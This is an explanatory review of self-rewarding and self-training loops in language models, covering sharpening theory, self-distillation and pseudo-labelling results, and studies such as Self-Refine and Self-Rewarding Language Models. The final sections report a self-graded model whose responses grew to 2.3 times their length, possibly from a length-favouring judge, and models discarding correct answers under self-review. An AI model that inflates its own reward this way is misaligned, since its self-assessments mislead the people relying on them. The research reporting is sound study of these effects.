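# Self-rewarding and self-training loops in language models: what theory explains about self-reward and learned representations

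## What a self-reward loop is and which two questions are open

A self-reward loop trains a language model on its own outputs, using scores that also come from the model. The model produces several answers to a question, a score computed from the same model ranks them, and a training step makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The procedure then repeats with the updated model. The loop uses no human labels or outside program to check the answers.

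Much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning and programming came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is training against answers that a program can check. Checkable answers take a lot of human labour to produce, as He, Zuo and colleagues point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), and they get scarcer as models approach expert level. A model that could mark its own work would remove that limit. It is unclear whether any model can do this reliably, and researchers used such methods for some years with little theory to explain them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, gave a theory for one simple case, in which an answer's score is the probability the model gives it.

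### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives π(y | x), the probability of the whole response y to a prompt x. The theory of these loops is mostly about this distribution over possible responses rather than the network. The base model, written π_base, is the distribution before the loop starts.

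The log-probability of a response is the logarithm of this product, which equals the sum of the token log-probabilities. Logarithms of numbers below one are negative, so every extra token lowers the sum. Ten tokens at probability 0.9 each add up to −1.05, and a hundred add up to −10.5, even though the model gave every token the same probability.

Entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how spread out a distribution π is. It is zero when one response has all the probability and large when many responses share it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π log(π/π_base), measures how far π has moved from π_base. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

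Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the responses in a set of prompt-response pairs more probable. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the model samples its own responses, each response receives a reward, and training raises or lowers its log-probability depending on whether that reward is above or below average. A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point by subtracting from the expected reward β times the KL divergence between the current model and the starting model, so a small β penalizes drift only weakly.

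### One round of the loop

Each round begins by sampling N responses to a prompt from the current model. Each response y then gets a self-reward r(y), which is any score computed from the model alone, without labels, people or tools. Huang and colleagues analyse two versions of the next step. The selecting version keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on those responses. The weighting version uses every response, through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The next round samples from the updated model. Implementations differ on whether the score changes too. In the 2024 theory, all scores come from the original model, π_base, while the methods that He and colleagues review recompute the score as the model changes.

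Without the weight update, the version of the loop that selects among answers is best-of-N sampling, a common way to get better answers from a fixed model by using N times the compute. Training uses that extra compute once and stores the result in the weights.

A self-reward loop updates the model's weights, unlike self-refinement, in which a prompt asks the model to criticise and rewrite its response. Self-refinement may improve that response, but it doesn't change the weights. Self-training is the broad term for updating a model's weights on its own outputs, whether or not they are scored. In theory, training on unscored outputs does nothing. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a short argument for this. If a successor R trains on samples from a model Q, its expected loss is the entropy of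 Q plus the KL divergence of Q from R. Only the second term depends on R, and it is zero when R equals Q, so an exact copy of Q minimises the loss. With finite samples, the copy is imperfect and on average loses a little diversity. The preprint also defends a much larger and more contentious thesis, but this step is elementary. It implies that when a loop moves a model in a useful direction, that direction comes from the score.

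Whether a self-training method is a self-reward loop depends on where the score comes from. STaR (2022), which *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) includes in its short history, repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning, but only when that reasoning reached the correct answer. This requires correct answers that are already known, so STaR is self-training but not a self-reward loop.

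### Three kinds of self-reward

Logit-based self-rewards are computed directly from the model's output probabilities. The simplest is log-probability, which can be divided by the number of tokens to remove the penalty for length. Others use the whole next-token distribution at each step. Negative entropy rewards a model for concentrating probability on a few tokens, and "self-certainty" rewards distance from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. All of these formulas reward the model for being confident.

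A majority-vote reward needs a final answer that a program can extract, such as a number. The model samples several responses, and each one earns 1 if its final answer is the most common in the batch and 0 otherwise. *CPMobius* (2026) presents this alongside the supervised version, where a response earns 1 if it matches a reference answer. The vote replaces the reference. Some papers call both "verifiable reward", which is confusing because a vote doesn't check whether an answer is correct. In effect, the vote estimates the total probability that the model gives to an answer over all the ways of reaching it, and ranking answers by that total can give a different result from ranking responses by log-probability. Suppose a model puts 0.10 on one short derivation ending in 12, and 0.02 on each of thirty derivations ending in 15. The single most probable response ends in 12, but the vote favors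 15 because its derivations have a total probability of 0.60.

The last kind of self-reward is the prompted self-score, which comes from asking the model to judge a response. Huang and colleagues did not experiment with it, but they note that it fits their framework. In this case, r(y) is the model's output when given a grading instruction, the original prompt and the candidate response. In practice, it differs from the other kinds because the judgement is itself generated text and depends on the instruction's wording.

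Papers on this subject use different terms. He et al. divide "intrinsic" rewards into certainty-based and ensemble-based rewards. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) uses the same division and notes that both kinds reinforce what the model is already confident about. He et al. exclude general "self-rewarding" methods that use a prompted judge from their analysis, and they classify self-verification as an external reward. A finding that intrinsic rewards fail therefore does not necessarily apply to prompted self-scores.

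### The optimum, worked for three answers

The weighting version of the loop has an exact solution. It seeks the distribution π that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base),

the expected reward minus the penalty. Both terms are averages over π, so they merge into a single one: −β times the average of log [π(y | x) / (π_base(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β))]. Up to a constant, that is −β times another KL divergence, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions agree. So the best π is

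π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs dividing by its total. Every response starts with the weight it had in the base model, and the reward multiplies that weight. A response with no probability at the start gets none at the end, however good it is.

If the reward is log-probability, r = log π_base, the exponential becomes a power of π_base, and the solution is π_base raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, this means squaring. For example, if the base model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The entropy drops from 1.03 to 0.85 (in natural logarithms). Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for such a shift towards the responses with the highest self-reward.

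A weaker penalty sharpens the model more. At β = 0.25, training raises the probabilities to the fifth power, and after normalization they are 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. Repeating the training has a similar effect. If a second round at β = 1 starts from the sharpened model and uses its new log-probabilities as the score, it squares the probabilities again, giving 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The selecting version has much the same effect. If the model draws two responses and keeps the more probable one, it keeps the first answer 75% of the time, the second 21% and the third 4%. Fine-tuning then moves the model towards those frequencies.

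Whether this helps depends on which answer is correct, and the formula does not include that information. If the first answer is correct, accuracy on this prompt rises from 0.50 to 0.66. If the second is correct, accuracy falls from 0.30 to 0.24, and further rounds lower it more.

The same formula applies to the other self-rewards. The table uses β = 1 throughout. Its values assume that the vote picks the first answer, as it would with a large enough sample, and that a hypothetical prompted judge scores the second answer 1 and the others 0.

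| Self-reward | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Log-probability | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Majority vote | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Prompted self-score | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

A log-probability reward never changes the order of the responses, and a vote over many samples keeps the leading answer in the lead. A prompted judge can rank a different answer first, which can correct the base model's mistakes but can also replace a correct top answer with a wrong one.

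### Why improvement is a puzzle at all

An old objection to self-reward loops is that the final model cannot contain more information about the correct answers than the base model had. Let X be the correct answers, Y the base model and Z the model after any number of rounds. Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. By the data-processing inequality, if Z is computed from Y alone, perhaps with some random numbers, then Z carries no more information about X than Y did. The samples, scores and updates all derive from Y, and although the prompts come from outside, they arrive without answers.

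Huang and colleagues accept this. They reply that models contain "hidden knowledge", which is present in the weights but hard to extract, and they present this as the dominant hypothesis in the field. They take the phrase from 2015 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others. On this view, self-training adds no knowledge and only makes existing knowledge easier to extract, so the gain is computational.

A model that picks the most likely token at each step can miss its most probable response. Suppose responses are two tokens long, and the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations each have probability 0.5. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9. Picking the most likely token at each step gives a response that starts with A and has probability 0.30, but the most probable response starts with B and has probability 0.36. Listing every possible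 response is easy for two tokens but infeasible for hundreds, and finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. Computing the probability of a given response is still easy, so a loop can sample many candidates, score them and train on those that score highest.

Zenil and colleagues quantify the same distinction using a list of n entries, all zero except for a single 1 in a random position. The list completely determines the position, regardless of who looks at it. For eight entries, the full information is 3 bits, but a reader who can inspect only four of them learns 2 bits on average. Inspecting more entries gives the reader more information without changing the list.

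Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and argue that computation creates information for an observer with limited computing power. Their main example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. They argue that the classical inequality misses what AlphaZero gained because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. This seems right as far as it goes, and it refutes the claim that a closed system can never get better at anything. It is weaker support for self-reward, because the rules of chess determine who has won and, as Zenil and colleagues stress, stay fixed however the player changes. In a self-reward loop, the model that produces the score also makes the errors the score would have to catch.

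So the hidden-knowledge hypothesis depends on the empirical condition that responses with a high self-reward also tend to be correct. Huang and colleagues say that this is unclear in advance, but they cite the successes of earlier self-training methods and their own experiments with log-probability as evidence that it often holds.

### The two open questions

Their paper concludes with two directions for further research. One is representation learning. They consider it a strength that the framework is agnostic about the model's structure, but they also ask for studies of specific architectures to "understand the representations that these models learn under self-training". A representation is the pattern of internal activations by which a network encodes a piece of information. The three-answer example shows why the theory cannot determine what these representations are. The theory predicts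 that 0.50 becomes 0.66, but many different changes inside a network could produce that shift. One network might only become more confident at the output while another reorganises how it encodes the problem, and their outputs on this prompt would be the same.

The other direction is "richer forms of self-reward". The theorems cover log-probability, but the empirical work that inspired them mostly used more elaborate self-rewards, particularly specific prompting techniques. The paper calls it important to understand "when and how these forms of self-improvement are beneficial". The last row of the table shows the simplest version of that problem. A prompted self-score can override the base model's preferences, and the theory for log-probability cannot predict whether it will override ones that were correct.

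## What self-training does to simpler learners (2020–2024)

The question about representations predates the 2024 theory of sharpening. From 2020 onwards, theorists studied what kernel methods, linear models and small feed-forward networks learn from their own outputs, because these learners are simple enough to analyze exactly.

Studies of simpler learners from 2020 to 2024 examined two procedures. In self-distillation, a model fits a set of labelled examples, its predictions replace the labels, and a new model of the same architecture fits those predictions. In pseudo-labelling, an existing classifier labels unlabelled examples and a new classifier trains on them. Neither procedure scores the outputs, and training on unscored outputs produces no improvement by itself, so any improvement has to come from another part of the setup. The results extend to language models only if language model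 training includes that part too.

### Self-distillation as repeated shrinking

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed regression with a penalty. A Hilbert space is, for this purpose, a collection of functions with a way of measuring size and angle. Given K training points, the learner picks the function with the smallest penalty (for curvature, say) among those whose mean squared error on the targets is at most a tolerance ε. This is equivalent to minimising the mean squared error plus c times the penalty, for a suitable c > 0. The predictions at the training points are then

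f = G(G + cI)⁻¹y,

where y lists the targets, I is the identity matrix, and G is a K × K matrix that measures how strongly the target at one training point pulls the fit at another. The penalty and the inputs determine G, and the targets play no part in it.

An eigenvector of G is a pattern of values over the training points that G only rescales, by a factor d called its eigenvalue. Any list of targets is a sum of such patterns. G multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue d by d, and (G + cI)⁻¹ divides it by c + d, so the fit keeps a fraction d/(c + d) of it. The next round uses these predictions as its targets and shrinks them again. If c stays fixed, a fraction (d/(c + d))^t of the original pattern remains after t rounds.

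With c = 0.1, a pattern with d = 1 keeps 0.91 of its size per round, and one with d = 0.1 keeps half. After five rounds, counting the first fit as round one, about 0.62 of the first pattern and 0.03 of the second remain.

The paper instead keeps the tolerance ε fixed and, in each round, chooses c so that the error against the current targets equals ε. As the targets shrink, ε becomes a larger share of them, so c rises and the shrinking accelerates. The table compares fixing c with fixing ε for a case with just these two patterns, both starting at size 1. The tolerance is about 0.13, which makes c equal to 0.1 in the first round.

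| Round | Fixed c: d = 1 | Fixed c: d = 0.1 | Fixed tolerance: c | Fixed tolerance: d = 1 | Fixed tolerance: d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.06 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.03 | – | 0 | 0 |

By the fourth round the targets are so small that the zero function fits them within the tolerance. The zero function also has the lowest possible penalty, so the learner picks it and every later round returns zero. Mobahi and colleagues prove that this collapse always happens eventually, but not before (‖y‖/√(Kε) − 1)/κ rounds, where ‖y‖ is the length of the original target vector and κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. This bound is loose, since in the two-pattern case it is less than one round and the fit lasts three.

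This explains why a few rounds help and many hurt. With a curvature penalty, smooth patterns have large eigenvalues and jagged patterns have small ones. Random label noise spreads over all the patterns, while a smooth target lies mostly in the smooth ones. The early rounds therefore remove more noise than signal, and later rounds remove mainly signal. Mobahi and colleagues show this on eleven noisy points from a sine wave, where the fit first improves and then flattens. They also ran more than ten rounds with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. Accuracy on the original training labels fell, while test accuracy rose at first and then declined.

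A single fit with a looser tolerance doesn't have the same effect as repeated rounds. However large c is, one fit can favour the d = 1 pattern over the d = 0.1 pattern by a factor of at most 10, the ratio of their eigenvalues, while five rounds at c = 0.1 favour it by a factor of 20. Self-distillation resembles sharpening, which also raises existing preferences to a power. But the available patterns are the same in every round, and the loop only reduces how many of them the solution uses, so a kernel learner of this kind can't acquire a new feature by training on itself.

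Without the penalty, the first fit reproduces the labels exactly, and so does every later one. The KL penalty usually used in self-reward loops does not push the model toward simple functions. The collapse to zero also has no literal counterpart in a language model, because its probabilities must sum to one.

*Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) shows that in linear regression, several rounds of self-distillation can reduce the excess risk (the error beyond that of the best possible predictor) by a factor as large as the number of input dimensions, compared with a single round. On regression tasks from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets, the mean squared error fell by up to 47%. Both figures are best cases, so they don't rule out eventual collapse if the rounds continue. The gains come from making better use of true labels, which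 a self-reward loop doesn't have.

### How a network can pick up features it had missed

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, give conditions under which self-distillation makes a neural network learn new features. They assume that the data are "multi-view", meaning that most examples contain several features that each suffice for classification. For example, a photograph of a car usually shows wheels, headlights and windows, any of which identifies it, but the wheels are hidden from some angles.

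The simplest version has two classes and four features. Features v₁ and v₂ indicate class 1, and v₃ and v₄ indicate class 2. In 80% of examples, both features of the correct class appear at full strength, and in the other 20% only one does. Every example also contains one feature from the wrong class at a tenth of full strength, just as a car's headlight can look a little like a cat's eye.

A network trained on such data first learns one feature per class, and its random initial weights determine which. That is enough to classify all the training examples with both features and half of the rest, or 90% in total. Once the network classifies these examples by a wide margin, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for it to learn a new feature, so it memorises them by fitting their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data.

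Suppose that a second network, with different initial weights, learned v₃ where the first learned v₄. On a class 1 image with a trace of v₃, the second network slightly raises its score for class 2, and the first network doesn't. The first network already classifies the image correctly, but training it to match the second network's scores forces it to detect v₃. The hard label "class 1" doesn't indicate that v₃ is present.

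The theorem covers a two-layer convolutional network and a large number of classes with two features each. Let μ be the share of examples that show only one feature of their class. A single network has learned that feature about half the time, so its test error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. After self-distillation, the student has both its own features and its teacher's, about three quarters of the total, so its error is at most 0.26μ. The gains in real networks were smaller. On CIFAR-100, self-distillation raised the accuracy of ResNet-34, a standard image network, from 71.7% to 73.1%, compared with 76.9% for the averaged output of ten networks. Some kernel versions of such networks gained about two points and others lost two or more, and Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that self-distillation generally doesn't help them. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) returned to the multi-view explanation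 and to the question of whether successive students keep getting better.

Text may well have multi-view structure, since a problem often has several clues that are each enough to solve it. But a self-reward loop fails the theorem's other condition, that teacher and student start from independent random weights, because it continues from the weights it already has. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that if the two networks are identical, their outputs don't differ and the weights don't change. To satisfy the theorem, the loop would need a second model pretrained from scratch, and the new features would then come from that model.

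### When wrong pseudo-labels correct themselves

In pseudo-labelling, a new classifier trains on labels produced by an old one, including the wrong labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which the new classifier still ends up more accurate than the old one.

Two inputs are neighbours if small changes, such as cropping an image or shifting its pixels slightly, can make them match. The "expansion" assumption is that, within a class, the neighbourhood of any small set of inputs has at least m times the set's probability. "Separation" means that such changes rarely move an input into another class. The model is then trained both to agree with the pseudo-labels and to make the same prediction for an input and its slightly changed versions.

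Suppose the new classifier copies the old one's mistakes on some set V. Consistency forces it to give the same wrong labels to V's neighbours. Expansion means that V has many more neighbours than members, and most of those neighbours have correct pseudo-labels because the old classifier is right most of the time. The new classifier therefore matches the pseudo-labels on V but contradicts a larger number of them on the neighbours. Unless V is very small, correcting the mistakes fits the pseudo-labels better than copying them.

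The resulting bound is

new error ≤ [2/(m − 1)] × old error + [2m/(m − 1)] × s,

where s is the share of inputs that a small change can carry into another class. The theorem needs m above 3 and an old classifier that is wrong on less than a third of every class. At m = 3 the first factor is 1 and the bound promises no improvement. At m = 6, which Wei and colleagues derive for a mixture of Gaussian clusters, an old error of 15% becomes at most 6% if s is negligible. For evidence that expansion is realistic, they searched the images that a generative model can produce, and found correctly classified neighbours close to misclassified images.

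A language model's prompts could plausibly satisfy these assumptions, since rewording a question usually preserves its answer. Its responses probably don't, because changing one digit can make a correct derivation incorrect, so right and wrong responses are neighbours and separation fails. The limit on initial errors is also restrictive, because the model often fails more than a third of the time on the problems where improvement matters most.

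*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves a stronger result under a stronger assumption about the data: the inputs form two round clusters, one per class, centred at opposite points. A linear classifier repeatedly labels a fresh batch of inputs and takes a gradient step on those labels. If its initial error is below a certain constant, it comes within δ of the lowest achievable error after roughly p/δ² unlabelled examples, where p is the number of dimensions. If the clusters are far enough apart, a number of labelled examples proportional to p is enough to train the initial classifier, however small δ is.

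This procedure is a close precursor of confidence-based self-reward, because it trains the classifier to be confident. The classifier supplies its own labels, so its loss depends only on how far each input lies from the decision boundary, and falls as that distance grows. A linear classifier could reduce this loss just by scaling up its weights, which makes every prediction more confident without changing any labels, so Frei and colleagues rescale the weights to length one after every step. The loss can then fall only if the boundary turns, and they prove that as long as the error is below the constant, each step on average turns it towards the line that best separates the clusters.

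For standard Gaussian clusters, the formula in the proof gives a constant of at most about 0.16%, so the theorem starts from a classifier that is already nearly perfect, even though the title refers to "weak learners". The algorithm probably works from much less accurate classifiers than the proof allows. Frei and colleagues also note that clustering methods can learn Gaussian mixtures without any labels and from fewer examples.

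The information comes from the unlabelled inputs, where the gap between the clusters is visible. Confidence helps because the correct boundary runs through that gap. Pseudo-labelling therefore doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, because every new batch of inputs brings information from outside the classifier. A language model can likewise get outside information from new prompts, but not from its own responses.

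### When the model writes its own inputs

In all of these theorems, the inputs come from a fixed dataset or distribution, and the learner affects only the labels. This is not true of autoregressive language models, which predict each token from the prompt and the tokens they have already written. An update that changes a model's outputs therefore also changes its inputs in the next round.

The two-token example from the previous section shows the effect if the less likely continuation after B is a single token with probability 0.1. One round of sharpening with β = 1 raises the share of responses that start with B from 40% to 42%. A second round, scored by the updated model, raises it to 51%. The part of the network that predicts second tokens then receives a different mix of first tokens, although the prompt is the same.

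In the kernel analysis, G therefore changes from round to round, so the shrinking factors no longer multiply along fixed patterns. Expansion and the initial error rate also depend on the input distribution, so a guarantee for the first round's distribution may not hold for the second's. A language model might still meet the conditions in every round, but that would need a separate proof.

Huang and colleagues describe these earlier guarantees as limited to "stylized setups" and believe that theirs is the first study of self-training in a general framework that includes language modelling. Their framework covers self-generated sequences but omits the features and eigenvectors that the earlier theorems described. Later work analysed the network's internals again, in a proof about transformers in November 2025 and a kernel analysis of self-reward in October 2026.

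## Loops in which the model is prompted to judge itself (2022–2024)

While theorists proved results about kernels and linear classifiers, other researchers ran loops on large language models and reported large gains. The first loops used majority votes among the model's answers, and later ones used the model's written judgements of its responses. Written judgements can cover essays and advice, which have no final answer to count, but they help only if the model recognises good responses more reliably than it produces them. In 2023, researchers began to dispute whether models can do this.

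### Training on the majority answer

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) ran one round of a loop with a majority-vote reward on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. For each training question, they sampled 32 responses, each with written-out reasoning and a final answer, and kept every response that reached the most common final answer. They did not use the correct answers at any step. In one of their examples, the question is the total price of a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses with a 20% tip. Two samples give $108, while a third leaves out the appetizer and gives $96, so the model trains on the first two.

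Each retained response became four training examples, with or without worked examples in the prompt and with or without the reasoning in the output. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 73.5% when the model wrote one answer per question, and from 74.4% to 82.1% when the final answer was chosen by a vote over many samples. A single answer after training was therefore almost as accurate as a vote before training, as one would expect if training stores the result of the extra sampling in the weights.

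The improvement in the vote itself is harder to explain. Sharpening each question separately doesn't change the leading answer, so it can't make a large vote more accurate. The test questions were also not in the training set. Something the model learned on the training questions must have changed its leading answer on some of the test questions, and the theory of sharpening for single prompts doesn't describe that. Accuracy also rose on kinds of test that the training data didn't include, for example from 35.8% to 39.0% on AQUA, a set of algebra problems.

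Huang, Gu and colleagues found that majority answers to the GSM8K training questions were correct more often when more samples supported them. Wrong majority answers tended to have fewer supporting samples, so they contributed fewer training examples. With UL2, a smaller public model, even majority voting gave correct answers to only 6.4% of the GSM8K test questions before training, so most of the training data was probably wrong. After training, UL2's single-answer accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, but its accuracy on one test of logical inference fell slightly.

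### Feedback in words

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, replaced the vote with written criticism. Their method uses one model and three prompts:

1. The first prompt asks for a response.
2. The second shows the model its response and asks for feedback that names a specific fault and a way to fix it.
3. The third shows the model the task, its earlier responses and the feedback on each, and asks for a better version.

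The second and third steps repeat until the feedback indicates that the response needs no more work, up to a maximum of four times. Self-Refine involves no training, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the ways to use more compute on a single answer.

The results for GPT-4 differ greatly between tasks:

| Task | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine | What the number measures |
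|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 | Share of comparisons won |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 | Share of comparisons won |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 | Share of comparisons won |
| Code readability | 27.4 | 56.2 | Share of variables with suitable names |
| Using 20–30 given concepts in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 | Coverage of the concepts |
| Speeding up programs | 27.3 | 36.0 | Share of programs optimised |
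| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.9 | 93.1 | Share of problems solved |

The paper's headline gain of about 20 percentage points averages these different quantities, so it isn't a gain in accuracy. On mathematics, where accuracy is the measure, the gain was close to zero for all three models in the main comparison. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, because the model usually couldn't tell whether its solution contained an error. On 94% of the mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. GPT-3.5 improved from 64.1% to 68.9% when correct labels were used to tell it which of its answers were wrong.

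They also examined 35 failures by hand, in mathematics and code optimisation. Feedback that put the error in the wrong place caused 33% of them, and feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix caused 61%. In the other 6%, the model received good feedback but carried it out badly. The effect of feedback varied by task. When the model was asked to keep revising without any feedback, it scored 48.0 on generating acronyms, compared with 56.4 with specific feedback, and zero on reversing sentiment, compared with 43.2.

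### The dispute over self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what happens to a model's reasoning when it isn't told whether its answer is right. They prompted a model to answer a question, review its answer, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one version, they used the correct label to stop the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, which they call intrinsic self-correction, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

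| Model and test | First answer | Labels decide when to stop | No labels, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The label raises accuracy even if the review is worthless, because the model keeps every correct answer and retries only the wrong ones. Each CommonSenseQA question has five answer options. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried, two extra attempts would have corrected half of its mistakes and raised its accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%. The reported figure is 89.7%, so almost all of the gain could have come from guessing.

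Without labels, the model also rewrites correct answers. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions, and when it changed one, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options are often plausible, asking it to look for problems made it abandon many correct answers. Some of the smaller declines could be chance, since GPT-4 answered only 200 questions each on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA and 100 on HotpotQA. GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% to 90.0% on GSM8K, a difference of three questions. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%, which is far too large a drop to be chance. Huang, Chen and colleagues also tried other wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

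"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" criticized two refinement methods from 2023, RCI and Reflexion, for relying on labels. Its objection to Self-Refine concerned the prompts. In Self-Refine's task of writing a text from 20–30 given concepts, the first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to include all of them, while the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. When the experiment was repeated with the original prompts, refinement raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. With the full instruction in the first prompt, the first response covered 81.8%, and refinement lowered that to 75.1%. So the apparent self-correction on this task came from an instruction that the first prompt could have included.

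Multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, also compared unfavourably with voting. With nine responses per question, debate solved 83.0% of GSM8K problems, while a majority vote over nine independent samples solved 88.2%.

The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Madaan and colleagues had already reported that Self-Refine barely changed accuracy in mathematics and that the model failed to notice its errors. Huang, Chen and colleagues accept that models can improve the style or safety of a response, because they can often tell when a response is inappropriate. Later papers continued the debate, including *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), which disagreed with Huang, Chen and colleagues, and *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for a self-correction "blind spot".

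### Training on the model's own grades

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the prompted self-score for training. Their judging prompt contains the user's question, the response and a scale of five points that add up:

- one point if the response is relevant and gives some information on the question;
- a second if it addresses a substantial part of the question;
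- a third if it answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way;
- a fourth if it is well organised, comprehensive and clearly written from the perspective of an AI assistant;
- a fifth if it is expert, insightful and fitted closely to the question.

The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total.

The starting point was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses and on 1,630 examples of grading. People had ranked the responses in the grading examples, but they hadn't written justifications or scores in this format. An earlier version of the model therefore generated both, and the researchers kept an evaluation only when its scores agreed with the human ranking. The result, M₁, entered the following loop:

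1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts that resemble the human-written ones.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. It grades every response three times, and the average is the response's score.
4. The responses with the highest and the lowest score form a preference pair. If the two scores are equal, the pair is dropped.
5. The model trains on the pairs and becomes the next model in the series.

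With scores of 4.3, 3.7, 4.7 and 2.0, for example, the third response is the winner, the fourth is the loser, and the other two go unused. The training step is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β [log (π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log (π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))]).

Here y_w is the winner, y_l the loser, π_ref the model at the start of the round, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser than it was under π_ref. The loss ignores the margin between their scores, so a pair scored 4.7 and 4.3 has the same influence as a pair scored 5 and 0. A small error by the judge can swap the winner and loser in the first pair. Pairs were still important, because fine-tuning on high-scoring responses alone didn't help.

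The first round used 3,964 pairs and produced M₂, and the second used 6,942 and produced M₃. GPT-4 compared the models' responses and preferred M₂'s to M₁'s in 55.5% of cases and M₁'s in 11.7%. It preferred M₃'s to M₂'s in 47.7% and M₂'s in 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, GPT-4 preferred M₁'s responses to GPT-4 Turbo's in 9.9% of cases, M₂'s in 15.4% and M₃'s in 20.4%.

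Some of this may be a preference for length, since the average response grew to 2.3 times its original length over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They also ran a small blind comparison on 50 prompts, with themselves as the annotators, and it too favoured the later models. Researchers have since tested a different possible bias, a judge's preference for text that is already likely under the model.

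The loop improved reasoning much less than general instruction-following. Accuracy fell from 60.3% for M₁ to 57.7% for M₃ on GSM8K, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of difficult science questions. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades out of 10, the combined score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17. The researchers suspect that their prompts contained too few reasoning problems. They may be right, but the dispute over self-correction also gives reason to expect this result, because the model has to find errors in its own reasoning.

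More surprisingly, the researchers claim that the model became a better judge during the loop, without any new examples of grading. Fine-tuning on human-ranked examples first raised its agreement with held-out human rankings of response pairs by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7% for M₁. The loop then added 3.0 points, raising agreement to 80.4% for M₂ and 81.7% for M₃. The wording of the grading prompt had a larger effect than either. Before the model was trained to grade, its agreement was 65.1% with an additive scale and 26.6% with a multiple-choice description of five quality levels.

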